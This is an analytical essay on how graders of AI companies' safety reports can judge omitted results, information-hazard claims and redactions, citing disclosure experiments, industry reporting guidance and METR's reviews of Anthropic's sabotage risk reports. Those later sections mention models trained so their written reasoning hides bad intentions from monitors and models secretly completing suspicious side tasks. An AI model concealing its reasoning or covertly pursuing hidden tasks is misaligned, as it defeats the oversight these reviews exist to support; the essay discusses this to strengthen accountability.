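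The senders instead revealed high numbers and hid low ones. How much they hid depended closely on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about blanks, at least without repeated feedback. A receiver in a laboratory can learn from seeing the hidden number after each round, but graders hardly ever get feedback and may never find out what a developer left out.

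Montero and Sheth ran a close replication at the University of Nottingham, with two receivers for each sender and no feedback between rounds. In the basic version, 34 senders and 68 receivers played 30 rounds.

| Secret number | Share of senders who revealed it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 2 | 27% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 84% |
| 5 | 90% |

The hidden numbers averaged 1.96 and the receivers guessed 2.26, so the receivers guessed somewhat too high. A grader who assumed the worst would have guessed too low, and by a larger margin. Of the 503 hidden numbers, about 77% were a 1 or a 2, but 9% were a 4 or a 5, and the senders who hid those high numbers lost money by doing so.

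One likely reason, discussed in *Information Unraveling and Limited Depth of Reasoning* (Benndorf, Kübler and Normann, 2025), is that many people don't reason far enough ahead. To see why a middling result is worth revealing, a sender has to predict that everyone with a better result will reveal theirs, and then work out what readers will think of those who stay silent. Companies have more time and better advisers than students in a laboratory, though a team rushing out a model report may not give it much thought either.

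Montero and Sheth also tried two changes that might have made receivers more sceptical. They let pairs of receivers chat before guessing, and in a separate version they described the game as a restaurant owner deciding whether to display a hygiene rating. Neither change significantly affected the guesses. Having several graders discuss a blank may therefore do little to correct their optimism, although expert graders with a written rule could well do better than students.

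A good reputation might make readers judge silence even more generously. In the *When Public Signals Backfire* experiment, receivers also saw a public signal related to the sender's information. The more favourable the signal, the higher they guessed after silence and the less senders disclosed. Receivers could end up knowing less than if they had seen no signal. For a safety report, the equivalent signal would be good test results for the developer's last model, or a grader's view that the developer is responsible. Scoring silence as a fixed zero protects against this effect better than grading on an overall impression.

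### Silence about the other tests

STREAM isn't much use for detecting unreported tests, so a developer can also mislead readers by choosing which tests to report. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of selective reporting with plain silence in an experiment with 414 students. The sender knew whether an urn was red or yellow and held some lettered balls drawn from it. Balls marked A were more common in the red urn, and balls marked D were more common in the yellow one. The sender could show the receiver a limited number of balls, and earned more when the receiver was more confident that the urn was red.

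Senders who could show all their balls often withheld some. Receivers who saw no balls overestimated the chance of red by 9.9 percentage points when the sender had one ball, and by 14.6 points when the sender had three. This agrees with the findings of Jin and colleagues.

When senders held 50 balls and could show three, they filled 97% of the available places, mostly with As, so there was almost no silence to penalise. Receivers became more suspicious as senders had more choice, but not suspicious enough. The correlation between the urn's true colour and the receiver's guess was 0.59 when senders held three balls and could show all three. A moderate amount of choice did no harm, as the correlation was 0.62 when senders showed three out of ten, but it fell to 0.15 when they showed three out of 50.

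Receivers in this experiment knew how many balls the sender held, but readers of a safety report usually don't know how many tests the developer ran, so they can't tell how suspicious to be. A grader could reduce this problem by giving credit for a full list of the tests run on the model, including those with no published result. Farina and colleagues found in theory that requiring more evidence from the same pool always helps the receiver, as long as the receiver can take it in.

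In the same experiment, a minority of senders held back favourable balls when the urn was yellow, apparently because they didn't want to deceive anyone. A developer might likewise leave out a reassuring score because it knows the test was broken. Scoring that omission as zero seems harsh, but the developer could avoid the penalty by publishing the score and disclosing the problem.

### Two older disclosure systems

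An article on VoxEU, where economists write for a general audience, discussed this research and concluded that policymakers should help customers interpret silence. Two environmental reporting systems do this in different ways.

CDP, a nonprofit once called the Carbon Disclosure Project, asks companies for environmental data on behalf of investors and large customers. It grades the answers from A down to D-. A company that doesn't answer CDP's request, or sends too little to score, gets an F. CDP says an F doesn't indicate a failure in environmental stewardship.

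As with the Transparency Index, companies are asked directly, so a missing answer is hard to explain as an oversight. The separate grade also places a heavy polluter that answers candidly above a company that ignored the request. But an F doesn't show whether a company never measured its emissions or measured them and withheld the figure.

The Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), which writes widely used standards for sustainability reports, makes companies give a reason. Its core standard, GRI 1: Foundation 2021, has applied to reports published since January 2023. A company that wants to claim full accordance with the standards must list each required item it left out and choose one of four reasons:

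- **Not applicable.** The company explains why the item doesn't apply to it.
- **Legal prohibitions.** It describes the specific prohibition.
- **Confidentiality constraints.** It describes the specific constraint.
- **Information unavailable or incomplete.** It specifies what is missing and why, and what it is doing to get the information and by when.

GRI allows no omissions for a few basic items, such as the company's list of its most important topics. If an item asks about a policy or committee that the company doesn't have, GRI sensibly lets the company meet the requirement by saying so.

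The closed list of reasons helps a grader distinguish between companies that would otherwise all be silent. A company that never collected the data has to say that the information is unavailable, and one that collected it but prefers to keep it private has to claim confidentiality or lie. However, the standard doesn't require an outsider to confirm the reason, and "confidentiality constraints" can cover a lot. For AI safety reports, the list would also need an entry for hazardous information, which doesn't clearly fit any of the four reasons.

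### Should silence score zero?

The simplest argument for scoring silence as zero is that the developer has reported nothing. For a completeness score, it doesn't matter whether the developer hid an alarming result or never ran the test, because readers learn nothing either way. With a zero, graders also don't have to guess at motives, and the experiments suggest that their guesses would be too generous.

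The objection to scoring silence as zero is that it treats "never tested" and "tested and hid it" alike, although hiding a result is usually worse. This is a serious problem if readers take the zero as evidence about the model itself. Suppose that outsiders in Dye's example with 100 developers treat every silence as a result of 0. Every developer with a result then publishes it, which is the purpose of the rule, but outsiders still treat the other 25 as the worst even though they have no result to publish.

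A completeness point has a milder effect, and in this example it isn't enough to get every result published. A point worth 0.1 to developers was enough to make everyone publish when the obstacle was a cost of 0.1. But when a quarter of developers have no result, the same point only lowers the threshold from 0.33 to about 0.24, so about 18 developers still hide their results, down from 25.

Letting developers say that they have no result works much better, provided that outsiders believe them.

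| How outsiders treat silence | Developers that publish a result | Developers that hide a result | Developers with no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the average of the silent group | 50 | 25 | 25, all silent |
| As a result of 0 | 75 | 0 | 25, all silent |
| As a result of 0, but they believe "we did not run this" | 75 | 0 | 25, all of whom say so |

Once the 25 developers that ran no test say so, any developer still silent must have a result, and the unravelling starts again. This is the main reason "we did not run this" should score above silence, though the statement is also useful to readers in itself.

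A developer with a bad result could lie and say that it never ran the test, but the people who ran it could expose that specific false claim. Silence carries no such risk and a vague statement carries little, so a grader should give credit for a statement that a test was not run only if the developer names the test and the model.

A developer's statement that it did not run a test should score below an actual result. If the statement earned full marks, a developer could skip an expensive test, admit it in one line and lose no marks. When a test matters to the release decision, not running it is also a failing that graders should mark down under safety practices, even if they give some credit for candour under completeness.

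A reasonable scale would give no credit for silence, a little for naming the test the developer didn't run, and somewhat more for a specific reason and a date, much like GRI's rule for unavailable information. In the invented virology example, the developer might write, "We did not run the laboratory test on this model because our contractor had no capacity before release. We expect results in March." Readers would then know what is missing from the safety case and could ask for the results in April if they hadn't been published.

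## When does an information hazard justify withholding?

A developer may say that missing content is too dangerous to publish. A grader who pushes for publication anyway could cause harm if the claim is true, but one who accepts the claim may be rewarding an excuse if it's false.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" in a 2011 paper. His examples of harmful true information range from weapon designs to film spoilers, so calling something an information hazard doesn't show that it should be withheld. Whether to withhold it depends on how bad the harm would be, how likely it is, and what readers lose without the information.

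Bostrom divided information hazards into many types. In a data hazard, the danger is in the details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. A developer can usually cut those details and publish the rest. An attention hazard is harder to avoid, because it comes from pointing people towards something they could already have found. Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote in 1999 that his side had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. By that logic, even publishing only the conclusion that a model helps beginners with virology carries some risk.

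*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI models can help people with limited training perform as well as experts or better. The researchers acknowledge that this finding is an attention hazard. They published it because hiding it would have made the risk harder to govern, but they gave only aggregate results and left out anything that would work as instructions.

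### What practitioners would publish

The most detailed guidance for biology tests comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop frontier models. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts 18 items by who should see them.

A developer should publish eleven of the items. It should state the study's question, the field of biology and the general method, such as a benchmark or a controlled trial. It should name the models it tested, give example tasks, explain how it calculated the results, summarise the main findings and state the study's limitations. If people took part, it should describe their biology training. For public benchmarks, it should report the methods and results in full.

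The Forum wants one sample question from every benchmark, with hazardous words such as a virus's name blacked out. It also wants human baselines, which it thinks are unlikely to increase the risk.

Four items are for trusted networks, which can include government agencies, researchers and other developers:

- complete threat models, which describe how an attacker could cause harm
- in-depth testing methods
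- detailed analysis of the results
- elicitation methods, which the Forum calls model enhancements

The last three items are specific weaknesses in a model, the training data that made it better at a biology test, and private question sets. Only the developer and a few others who need them, such as the evaluator or a national security agency, would see these. The Forum would let developers share a weakness more widely after fixing it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

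The Forum's experts disagreed about whether model enhancements should be public. Many thought they should, but not enough agreed to put them on the public list. The Forum suggests that developers could still publish the hours they spent on enhancements or the general approach, such as giving the model tools. This would help readers interpret the results, since a score of 68% after an afternoon's work means something different from the same score after three months.

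Eight of the 18 items can also move between tiers depending on the results. For example, the Forum would keep a model's name private if naming it would expose a serious, unfixed weakness, unless the model was already public. This reason for withholding a name would rarely apply to a model report, which names the model on its cover.

A more important exception applies when a model crosses a danger threshold. The Forum says researchers may then keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish little more than the overall risk level. Some experts it consulted want more openness than usual when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. This makes sense, because outsiders need to check that claim and there is less to protect when a model can't help an attacker. The test questions might still be dangerous in themselves, but a developer that reports low risk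 will struggle to justify withholding its methods too.

Developers have an interest in this guidance because it would bind them. That makes the public list especially useful to graders, since a company can hardly call a human baseline hazardous when its own industry body recommends publishing one. The restricted lists deserve more suspicion, and the Forum cites both misuse and commercial concerns as reasons to keep training data private.

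SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, withholds material from its reports as hazardous only after it has checked the material against a reference list called the BioTIER refusal set, consulted people in universities, civil society and government, or done both. It also protects intellectual property. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information, but they can't make it remove results to hide poor performance or unfavourable findings. SecureBio states whether each redaction materially affects its conclusions.

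SecureBio also publishes more about its methods than the Forum recommends, including the tools and settings it used. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) discloses that OpenAI turned off its biological content filters for the tests and that the model was highly capable on all of SecureBio's biology benchmarks. If biosecurity specialists are willing to publish that, other developers need a good reason to withhold a similar conclusion.

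Canada's guidance differs from the Forum's mainly in its default. The Forum would share information more widely only when there is high confidence that doing so won't create a hazard. ISED, the government department that houses the Canadian AI Safety Institute, tells evaluators in *What information should AI evaluators share?* to be as transparent as possible by default. They should decide deliberately whether to withhold datasets with dangerous content, insights from adversarial testing that would help attackers, and test questions that could leak into training data.

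ISED also recommends substitutes for what evaluators withhold. If a question set is too dangerous to publish, they can describe how they built and checked it, and perhaps write harmless synthetic examples. ISED recommends confidence intervals for almost every evaluation. A model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has a 95% interval of about 74% to 89%, so a rival that gets 87 may be no better. Publishing that interval seems very unlikely to help anyone build a weapon.

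The Canadian default works better for scores and statistics, where "high confidence" that nothing bad could follow is an impossible standard. The Forum's caution is more appropriate for working methods of attack, because nobody can take them back after publication. A grader could combine the two like this:

| Part of the report | Could it help an attacker? | What a grader should expect in public | What the developer may withhold |
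|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Rarely, though it may attract attention | The risk level and the main reasons for it | Details of a new threat |
| Score | Rarely | The overall score, even for a private test | A breakdown that exposes a specific weakness |
| Sample size | No | The number of questions, runs and participants | Nothing |
| Error bars | No | A confidence interval or similar measure | Nothing |
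| Human baseline | Very unlikely | The human score and the participants' expertise | Participants' names |
| Model version | Rarely | The version and which safeguards were active | The identity of an unreleased model with an unfixed weakness |
| Threat model | Sometimes | Who might cause harm, and roughly how the model could help | The full attack scenario |
| Elicitation | Sometimes | The effort, the types of tool and the general approach | Prompts or training methods that unlock dangerous abilities |
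| Test questions | Sometimes | One redacted or synthetic example, and how experts checked the set | The full set and its answers |
| Laboratory protocols | Often | The type of task and its difficulty | The steps and materials |
| Bypass methods | Often, until the developer fixes the flaw | Whether testers got past the safeguards, and roughly how much work it took | The working method |

Developers already publish alarming conclusions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI treated GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as highly capable under its safety framework, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered an early warning for chemical and biological risk. Both companies added safeguards. Once a model is on sale, attackers can test its capabilities themselves, so withholding its score mostly keeps the information from the public. The argument for secrecy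 is stronger for a model that only the company's staff can use.

Threat models are more contested. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* includes a criterion for publishing them with the dangerous parts redacted, whereas the Forum would share complete ones only with trusted contacts. Publishing an outline should satisfy both. One company that named the broad stages of a biological attack but published no details scored 25% on that paper's criterion.

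### How many omissions could a hazard explain?

Reed and colleagues compared the o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reports on 23 of STREAM's criteria, which is a good test of whether information hazards explain what developers leave out. Sixteen of the criteria were at least partly satisfied by one or more reports, and eight of those were fully satisfied by at least one. No report even partly satisfied any of the other seven.

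Each report satisfied far fewer criteria than the three did together. Anthropic's satisfied at most 11 of 23 criteria for a single test, even counting partial marks, and Google's satisfied at most 5 of 19. If one company can safely publish a type of detail, its rivals usually can too.

Reed and colleagues single out three of the seven criteria that nobody met. Hazards could explain the lack of sample questions and full accounts of elicitation, although contamination and commercial value are also plausible reasons. They point out that OpenAI had published redacted biology questions in 2024, so it had already found a way to share sample questions. The third criterion requires developers to say what evidence would have changed their conclusion. Hazards are a poor explanation for that omission, and Reed and colleagues suggest instead that companies may prefer to weigh the evidence as a whole,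 without fixed thresholds.

A critique called *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* makes a similar complaint about o3. OpenAI concluded that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. On three of its four knowledge and troubleshooting tests, o3 matched or beat the experts. OpenAI didn't explain why these results fell short of its danger threshold, though it could have done so without publishing any test questions.

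Google's missing human baseline is an even clearer example of an omission that a hazard can't explain, because the expert scores were already public. Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. The comparison isn't perfect, because the experts took a harder version of the virology test, but the omission was still material.

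It's possible to put a rough limit on how much hazards could explain. Of STREAM's 28 criteria, only about five ask for anything that an attacker might use:

- the threat model
- the sample question
- the safeguards active during testing
- the elicitation methods
- the results under other test conditions

This count is generous, since a developer can safely publish at least part of each item. The o3 report missed 9 of 20 criteria on its laboratory protocol test. Even if a hazard explained five of those gaps, the most it could, four would remain. The best-documented test in the Claude report would still have at least seven gaps, and the one in the Gemini report at least nine.

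These figures depend on judgement. Two analysts independently scored most of the tests, but only one did the first assessment of Gemini. The three researchers then discussed every score and invited the companies to object.

The reports are also from spring 2025, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was getting more detailed. Later comparisons cover more companies but don't score each test as closely. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) recorded that Meta's report on Llama 4 mentioned expert-designed tests of whether the model could help attackers, without giving their methods or scope. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits OpenAI with a broader set of evaluations, but that doesn't show whether OpenAI now publishes its sample questions. The 2025 numbers are therefore better evidence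 about what information hazards can explain than about any company's current reports.

### The bird flu papers

Specialists who read the same material can disagree about whether it's too dangerous to publish. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. They submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

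That December, the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. The board feared that the full papers could help someone cause a pandemic. Critics replied that scientists monitoring bird flu needed the details to recognise dangerous changes in the wild. Fouchier had already presented his results at a conference.

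One compromise was to publish redacted papers and give the full versions to people with a legitimate need. But no working system existed for deciding who qualified or keeping the details from spreading further. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay.

The board reviewed revised versions in March and changed its mind. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper, and by 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. The board now thought the papers wouldn't immediately enable misuse and that the details could help surveillance. Fouchier had also clarified that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air didn't die of it. Both papers appeared in full that year. Michael Osterholm, who had voted against publishing Fouchier's, complained that the organisers had designed the meeting to produce a vote for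 publication.

The split vote shows the risk of relying on one expert's opinion that something is hazardous. A grader should find out the expert's reasons and whether other reviewers disagreed. Even the board's most restrictive advice left readers with the main conclusions, including the fact that the experiments had worked. A developer that blacks out a whole section on biology gives readers less than that.

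### The 2026 cryptography findings

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. They said the findings posed no immediate threat and didn't affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which protect data against future quantum computers. They aren't publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

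The hazard claim has some outside support. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned about the findings from the US National Security Agency. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the centre's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, as saying that the discovery is new and valid, and that it poses no immediate threat. Whitehouse didn't explain what his agency had seen, but his statement is much stronger evidence than the companies' word alone.

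Anthropic also published a separate, theoretical attack on some post-quantum schemes that same week. Carrying it out would take quantum computing resources far beyond anything available. Publishing that result makes Anthropic's decision to withhold the more practical attack easier to believe.

The main disagreement was about whether the research should continue. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this work, and that intelligence officials feared China could steal it. VandeHei couldn't establish whether all the companies agreed. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, the NSA was also considering security clearances for sensitive research and limits on what commercial AI users could do.

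Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, opposed slowing the research down. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that people trust encryption because generations of researchers have tried and failed to break it. She doubts that a few laboratories or one country can contain a mathematical discovery, so she thinks a pause could leave defenders less prepared while adversaries carry on. She has a commercial interest in the subject because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on it.

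Goldwasser supports careful disclosure, especially when defenders need time to respond. Developers therefore can't cite her to justify publishing a working attack, and officials can't treat her support for temporary secrecy as support for a pause. Similarly, a developer may have to withhold a dangerous result from its safety report, but that doesn't excuse it from running the test.

Secrecy also did harm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of mixed messages in which even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was. Cryptocurrency prices plunged. The joint statement said that the new standards don't share the weaknesses and that both companies plan to move their own systems to them in the first half of 2027. This gave people something useful to act on without revealing an attack.

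Secrecy about dates is harder to justify than secrecy about methods. Dates might help a rival government estimate how quickly the models are improving. But the companies say they reported the weaknesses "promptly", and readers would need the dates to check that. VandeHei reports that private discussions had been going on since the summer.

### Four tests for a hazard claim

A developer that withholds content as an information hazard should identify the type of content it removed, the harm it fears and, if possible, when the danger will pass. A specialist could later check a claim like "We removed a method for bypassing our filters and will describe it once we have fixed the flaw", but not "Removed for safety", which could cover anything. If the developer fixes the flaw and still doesn't describe the method, a grader can stop accepting the explanation.

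**Is the information already public?** A developer can't plausibly call a benchmark's human score hazardous if the benchmark's creators have published it. Collecting scattered public facts into one clear guide can still create a new danger. A developer that withholds information for this reason should explain what its version would add to existing sources.

The most useful test is probably whether the developer could publish a summary instead, because a grader can apply it without seeing the hidden content. A developer can nearly always publish a score and sample size without the questions, or say that testers beat a safeguard without explaining how. If the developer withholds even the summary, the hazard doesn't explain the omission. Once there is a summary, the grader can consider whether withholding the rest is justified. STREAM's allowance for sensitive details that an outsider has seen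 should cover only what the developer still withholds after publishing a summary.

A developer that gains commercially from withholding would want secrecy even if there were no danger, so a grader should ask for stronger outside evidence of the hazard. The hazard may still be real, because some prompting methods might help both attackers and competitors. A grader can also check when the withholding began. If a company published the same kind of detail when its models scored poorly and stopped when the results became alarming, it may have found a real hazard or may be avoiding bad publicity. An independent reviewer would need to see the content to tell which.

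In the invented virology test, "[Biology results removed for public safety]" doesn't justify withholding the results, because it doesn't identify a hazard and the developer could have published the score safely. A better version would be: "The model scored 68% on 50 questions, against 54% for practising virologists. We removed the virus's name and two steps from the sample question because they could help someone repeat a dangerous procedure. Two outside biosecurity specialists read the full question and agreed." A grader would still want to hear from the specialists, but readers would have the result and know what was missing.

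## How can a grader judge a redaction?

A grader almost never reads the text that a developer blacked out, but can find some clues in the published version about whether the redaction was fair. Occasionally, an outsider who has read the full version publishes an opinion on the redaction. The most detailed opinions come from METR, a nonprofit evaluator that has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025.

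### What the published text shows

A grader can most easily check whether the developer marked each redaction in place. If a developer writes only "We have left out some sensitive details" in its introduction, readers can't tell which claims those details supported. They can tell which argument to be careful with if the redaction is marked where it occurs, such as in the middle of the biology section.

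A grader should also consider how much text was removed. "[REDACTED]" could stand for one word or ten pages, and a developer can nearly always safely state the length, as McCaslin and colleagues did in their made-up biology question. But length is a poor guide to importance, since cutting the virologists' "54%" from the invented test would remove only three characters.

A developer may give only a category as its reason for a redaction, such as "intellectual property". That helps a little, because a grader can check whether the surrounding text is about something a competitor would want. A specific reason, such as "We removed the number of training runs because it would reveal our budget", is much easier to check.

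The most informative check is to delete the redacted passage entirely and see whether the claim around it still stands. The developer of the virology test might publish either of these:

- "The model scored 68%, against 54% for practising virologists. [Redacted: the name of the company that wrote the questions.]"
- "The model scored 68%. We don't consider this alarming because [two sentences redacted: commercially sensitive]."

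Readers lose nothing important when the developer hides the company's name, but when it hides its reasons for not being alarmed, they can't check its conclusion. The developer may have had a good reason for the redaction, but a grader still shouldn't give credit for an explanation nobody outside the developer can read.

This check can miss a cut caveat, because the remaining claim may read perfectly well without it. A grader also can't spot unmarked cuts, or tell whether the hidden text fits the reason given for hiding it, without reading both the redacted and unredacted versions.

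### The pilot sabotage report

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a trial risk report about sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. It argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic gave METR the full draft and a version with its planned redactions, and asked METR to comment publicly on the argument and the redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), published that October, applied four tests to the redactions.

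| Test | What the reviewer asks | METR's answer for the pilot report |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What kind of material did the developer remove, and how much? | Fairly small technical details, all marked in place |
| Justification | Does the reviewer agree with the reasons given in public? | Yes |
| Balance | Is the trade-off between the developer's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency reasonable? | Yes |
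| Materiality | Does any hidden text bear on the reviewer's substantive disagreements with the report? | Two sets of details mattered to METR's overall assessment |

Anthropic had removed details of how it filters training data, how it trains its models, how its models differ between generations, and how far its internal research had progressed. METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked each of these cuts where it occurred. This finding is modest, but ordinary readers could not have established it, and it lets them read the unmarked parts without wondering whether anything was removed.

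Anthropic's reasons for the redactions were to prevent misuse and to protect commercially sensitive information. METR agreed that the redacted text fit those reasons and that rivals could plausibly benefit from it. It also thought that publishing any of the text would have done little for transparency or safety and might have been harmful.

The material redactions concerned how much more capable each model was than the one before. Anthropic's case relied partly on Opus 4 not being dramatically more capable than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7. One way to measure such an increase in capability is effective compute, an estimate of how much computation a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. Anthropic had redacted its estimate, along with details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4, so readers of the public version couldn't tell how large either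 increase was.

METR recommended that Anthropic summarise the hidden information. In the final public version, Anthropic disclosed that it had shared an estimate of the increase in effective compute for Opus 4 and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed. Readers didn't get the figures, but they learned what kind of evidence supported the claim and that an outsider had seen it. METR considered the remaining redactions appropriate.

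A redaction can be justified and still be material, so a grader needs to record both. METR agreed that the report's conclusion extended to Opus 4.1, but it relied on redacted information, so readers without access have to take METR's word for it. METR couldn't directly verify the accuracy of Anthropic's compute estimates, so its attestation shows only that the estimates existed and seemed to support the argument.

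The materiality test is also awkwardly worded, because it covers only hidden text that bears on the reviewer's *disagreements*. A reviewer who agreed with everything in a report could truthfully answer that no redaction was material, even if the agreement depended entirely on a redacted page. METR avoided this problem by also naming the redactions that mattered to its assessment as a whole. Other reviewers should do the same, because readers most need help with conclusions they can't check.

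METR's most consequential discovery came from a list of assumptions it had asked Anthropic to confirm, not from the redactions. One was that nobody had trained the model to make its written reasoning look innocent. Such training could teach a model to hide bad intentions from anyone monitoring that reasoning. Anthropic first indicated that it had applied a negligible amount of this kind of training pressure. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the amount may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

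METR checked some of the other answers by interviewing one employee who hadn't seen them, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It had wanted to interview more people before publication. Over the process, the issues on METR's list fell from 17 minor and six significant to nine minor and three significant. Some of that drop came from Anthropic improving the text, and a grader comparing only final versions would miss this benefit of outside review.

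### Evidence that never reached the report

Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 had five redactions, each with a footnote. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) used the same four tests and examined the labels closely.

Anthropic had labelled four of the redactions "intellectual property protection". METR found that one of these passages contained no intellectual property but was commercially sensitive, which Anthropic had also said. Anthropic labelled the fifth redaction "public safety reasons", and METR would have added operational security. A reader with the full text can make small corrections like these.

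METR judged that publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding of the risk. It did think Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside. METR didn't specify which passage, but if it had, a grader could reasonably have made a small deduction for it. Reviewers could make their opinions more useful by numbering the redactions.

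The redacted passages turned out not to have much influence on METR's conclusions. METR learned more from its private correspondence with Anthropic, and some of the answers changed how it rated the evidence:

- Anthropic had scanned its training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises, for any that rewarded seeking power. The scan failed on 4% of them. Anthropic had people carry out a basic check that those unscanned environments didn't look more worrying than the others, which removed much of METR's doubt.
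- Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was better than earlier models at secretly completing suspicious side tasks. It told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower.
- Information about changes in scale and training led METR to conclude that Opus 4.6 might differ too much from Opus 4.5 for the older model's good behaviour to offer strong reassurance.

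The faulty experiments show that hidden information can ease some concerns and raise others. METR became slightly less worried about the model's ability to hide what it was doing, but slightly more inclined to suspect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments. A grader who only counted redactions would miss both changes, because Anthropic had never put the information in the report. METR didn't assess whether Anthropic should have included it.

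The automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is a more serious case. It relied heavily on unpublished evidence: internal tests of research ability, monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up the company's work, and a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic published summaries of the results. Judged by its redactions, the section would still count as completely open, because it contained none that Anthropic wanted METR to comment on.

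The survey mattered most because Opus 4.6 had already done too well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for those tests to rule anything out. On the crucial question, Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the questionnaire. The lowest probability an employee could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 45% would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was 0.1%. Employees were also told at the start that Anthropic would use the questionnaire to rule a danger level in or out, and the crucial question was in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see".

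Five of the 16 had initially given more worrying answers. Anthropic contacted them to clarify, and four then chose the lowest option. The fifth never directly answered the question, so METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that one person didn't answer directly and the other 15 put the chance below 50%, which is a much weaker finding than the one readers got.

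METR expected Anthropic to correct the count and wrote an updated review on that assumption. Apart from the count, METR found the summaries broadly consistent with the information it had received privately, but it thought the survey could not support a conclusion of very low risk.

| Anthropic document | Redactions that METR assessed | What METR relied on beyond them |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, 2025 | A small number, all marked | Answers to a list of assumptions, further written evidence, one employee interview |
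| Sabotage report on Opus 4.6, 2026 | Five, all marked | Answers to more than two dozen questions |
| Automated research section, February 2026 | None | Survey questions, monitoring results, details of the model's mistakes |

A completeness rule that deducted points for each redaction would have ranked the automated research section highest, although it was the only one of the three sections whose evidence METR called inadequate. The rule would also have scored Anthropic higher for omitting the survey questions than for including them with a few words blacked out, even though the redacted questions would have told readers more.

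A grader can avoid this mistake without any private access. For each main conclusion in a report, the grader lists the evidence the developer says it relied on and records whether readers can see that evidence, only a summary of it, or nothing. Anthropic said it relied mainly on the survey, so a grader could have noticed at once that the questions and answer options were missing, and asked why. There is no obvious safety or commercial reason to hide the words "<50% chance".

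### Anthropic's rules for redactions

Anthropic has turned these trial reviews into a written procedure. Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 2026, Anthropic must disclose the existence of each redaction in the public version of a risk report. It aims to justify each one briefly, but warns that many justifications will be "very high-level". It lists legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy as grounds for redaction, but the list is open-ended.

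Anthropic's duty to disclose each redaction is valuable because a grader can hold the company to it. If a former employee or reviewer revealed an unmarked cut, that would show Anthropic had broken a specific public promise. The duty to justify each redaction is harder to enforce, because a brief, high-level reason such as "intellectual property" would meet the policy whether the hidden text was a training recipe or an embarrassing score on a secret test.

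External review is compulsory only when a report meets two conditions. It must cover a "highly capable" model and it must be "significantly redacted".

A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes this as a very high bar.

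A report is significantly redacted if it omits information that "a reasonable external safety researcher would consider important" for judging the overall risk, so that someone with only the public version couldn't meaningfully decide whether to agree with it. This is a good definition of a material redaction because it depends on what readers can conclude rather than how many passages are blacked out, and it covers agreement as well as disagreement.

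Its main weakness is that it covers only redactions. The February section on automated research contained no redactions for METR to assess, so it could hardly have counted as significantly redacted, even though METR wouldn't have reached the same conclusion from the published evidence. Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic promises to include its evaluation results and anything else material to its analysis. Leaving out the survey questions might breach that promise, but it wouldn't trigger a review.

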